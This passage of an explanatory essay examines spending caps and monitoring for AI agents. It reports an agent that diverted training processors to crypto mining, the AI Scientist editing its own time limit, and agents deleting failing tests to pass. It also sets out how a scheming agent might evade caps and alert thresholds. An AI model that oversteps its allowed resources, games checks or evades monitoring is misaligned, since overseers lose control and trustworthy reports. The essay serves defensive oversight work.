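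The case is good evidence that an agent can divert resources without instructions, but much weaker evidence of a motive. Mining used processors that the training run needed, so it was a strange way to get computing power for the task. Coins could in principle buy more, but in its account of the incident, the team didn't report who would have received them, whether the agent could have spent them, or how many episodes involved mining. Nor did the team rule out simpler explanations, such as the model reproducing mining code from its training data.

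The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase leaves it unclear whether the model was pursuing a goal, since "instrumental" suggests that it was and "side effects" suggests that it wasn't. If the model was repeating a pattern it had picked up, better training data might remove the behaviour. If it had worked out that money is useful, more capable models would probably do the same thing more often and hide it better.

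### An agent that edited its own time limit

An older case involves the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI presented in 2024. It came up with machine-learning experiments, wrote and ran the code, and wrote papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

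This fits Omohundro's remark about barriers on a very small scale. A human programmer whose experiment timed out might make the same edit without wanting power over anything. Nothing in the account suggests that the extra time was for anything other than finishing the experiment. The limit failed because it was in code that the system could change.

In another run, the AI Scientist wrote a program that kept restarting itself, and the number of running copies grew until a person stepped in. In a third, it saved its progress after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Both look like ordinary programming mistakes, and they used far more resources than the attempt to extend the time limit needed. An agent can therefore endanger its host without seeking extra resources.

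The AI Scientist is one of many systems that have found ways around their constraints. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly documented. It mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, so it is useful evidence that such things happen in normal research. It can't show how often they happen, because the accounts were chosen for being surprising.

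A spending cap stops both a broken loop and a scheming agent when the money runs out. But enforcement must account for the scheming agent's attempts to get around the cap, which a broken loop won't make.

### Harm that a cap doesn't reach

An agent can delete a database, publish a password or send a false warning to every customer for less than a cent. No budget large enough for useful work would prevent these acts, so permissions have to. A budget can only help prevent harm that takes many steps or repetitions. For example, it can stop an agent from sending a million false warnings if each one uses up some of the budget.

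A budget also limits only the usage it measures. A limit on ROME's tokens would not have stopped most of the mining, because a mining program needs hardly any tokens once it is running. A quota on the number of processors might not have stopped it either, since the project already had those processors. If an agent used a stolen key, its usage would appear on someone else's bill.

The usual and correct remedy is to isolate the agent so that it can reach nothing except through metered channels, but complete isolation is hard to achieve. The ROME team had its own isolation system, with rules on what each agent could reach over the network, and reports that the behaviour still went outside the intended boundaries. Zhang, who built the Agent libOS runtime, similarly cautions that a refusal by the runtime proves only that it blocked that action, and that the agent may have another way to affect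 the machine. An owner should therefore test the isolation by trying to break out of it, and compare the metered use with the total load on the machine.

Small budgets can add up to a large one. Charging sub-agents' use to the agent that started them prevents this within one run, but someone can still start a hundred separate runs or open a hundred accounts. In AISI's illustration, a model has a 5% chance of success with 2 million tokens. Twenty-five such attempts use 50 million tokens in total, and if they are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 30% for a single attempt with all 50 million.

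That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a 5% success rate may mean that the model always solves the same easy 5% of tasks and never solves the others, in which case extra attempts achieve nothing. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over separate attempts helped least on tasks where each step builds on the last. In their study, though, no attempt could use the results of another. Agents that leave notes in a shared folder could continue each other's work, and 25 small budgets would then be nearly as good as one large one. An owner can counter this with a cap on the whole task or team. When the runs come from different customers' accounts, only the provider can notice that they are working together.

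A tight cap can also stop protective work. AISI used several recent models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of one of its own systems. Every model found problems worth fixing, and AISI expects that models could find more with larger token budgets. A defender's cap doesn't limit attackers who pay for their own tokens, so a company that gives its security agents 2 million tokens may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with 50 million.

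A company can give security work a large budget but narrow permissions, such as permission to examine a copy of the system but not change the original. It can also review the work more often. Safety tests also need large budgets. AISI warns that tests with small budgets can make a model look less dangerous than it is, so a company should test an agent with at least as many tokens as the agent will have in use, and preferably as many as a determined attacker could buy.

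### A budget as a warning signal

A budget can also be useful without stopping anything. If similar tasks usually cost $3 and one has reached $15, a soft limit can alert someone while the work continues. The extra spending may come from a loop, an attack, a diversion like ROME's or a harder task.

Most such alerts will be false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. In this invented example, a company runs 10,000 agents a month, and 10 of them do something they shouldn't:

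| Alert when | False alarms | Bad runs caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost is above the 99th percentile of normal runs | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Cost is above the 99.9th percentile | 10 | 3 | 23% |
| Cost is above the 99th percentile and the agent contacts an unfamiliar outside address | 1 | 4 | 80% |

At the lowest threshold, a reviewer would check about 17 harmless runs for every bad one. At two minutes each, the 106 alerts would take only three and a half hours a month, but a reviewer who has seen fifty false alarms in a row may stop reading alerts carefully. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad runs.

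Combining two signals works much better here, but only because the example assumes that 1% of normal runs contact an unfamiliar address and that expensive runs are no more likely to do so than cheap ones. A long research task would often be expensive and contact unfamiliar addresses. The company can reduce this problem by comparing each run with others of the same type, such as research or refunds.

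An unusually low cost is also worth checking. An agent that normally spends $8 on a software repair and finishes one for 50 cents may have found a better method, or it may have deleted the failing test. Dharna and colleagues describe systems that met the literal terms of a task without doing what their designers wanted, and such a shortcut can easily cost less than the real work.

A slow diversion is harder to catch. Suppose a project uses an average of 1,000 processor-hours a day, with a standard deviation of 50, and an agent diverts 20 a day. Nobody would notice that on any one day. Over 30 days the diversion adds up to 600 processor-hours, while the standard deviation of the monthly total is only about 274 if the days vary independently. A monthly check has a reasonable chance of finding a diversion that daily checks would miss. An agent that knows the alert threshold could still stay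 well below it, so the owner should keep the threshold separate from any budget the agent can see.

An alert signals unusual activity but seldom identifies the cause. The ROME team got a clear warning from the firewall but didn't suspect the agent at first. They found the cause by matching the traffic to accurately timestamped records of the agent's actions. A company that wants to use budgets as an alarm needs the same kind of records for spending, stored where the agent can't edit them.
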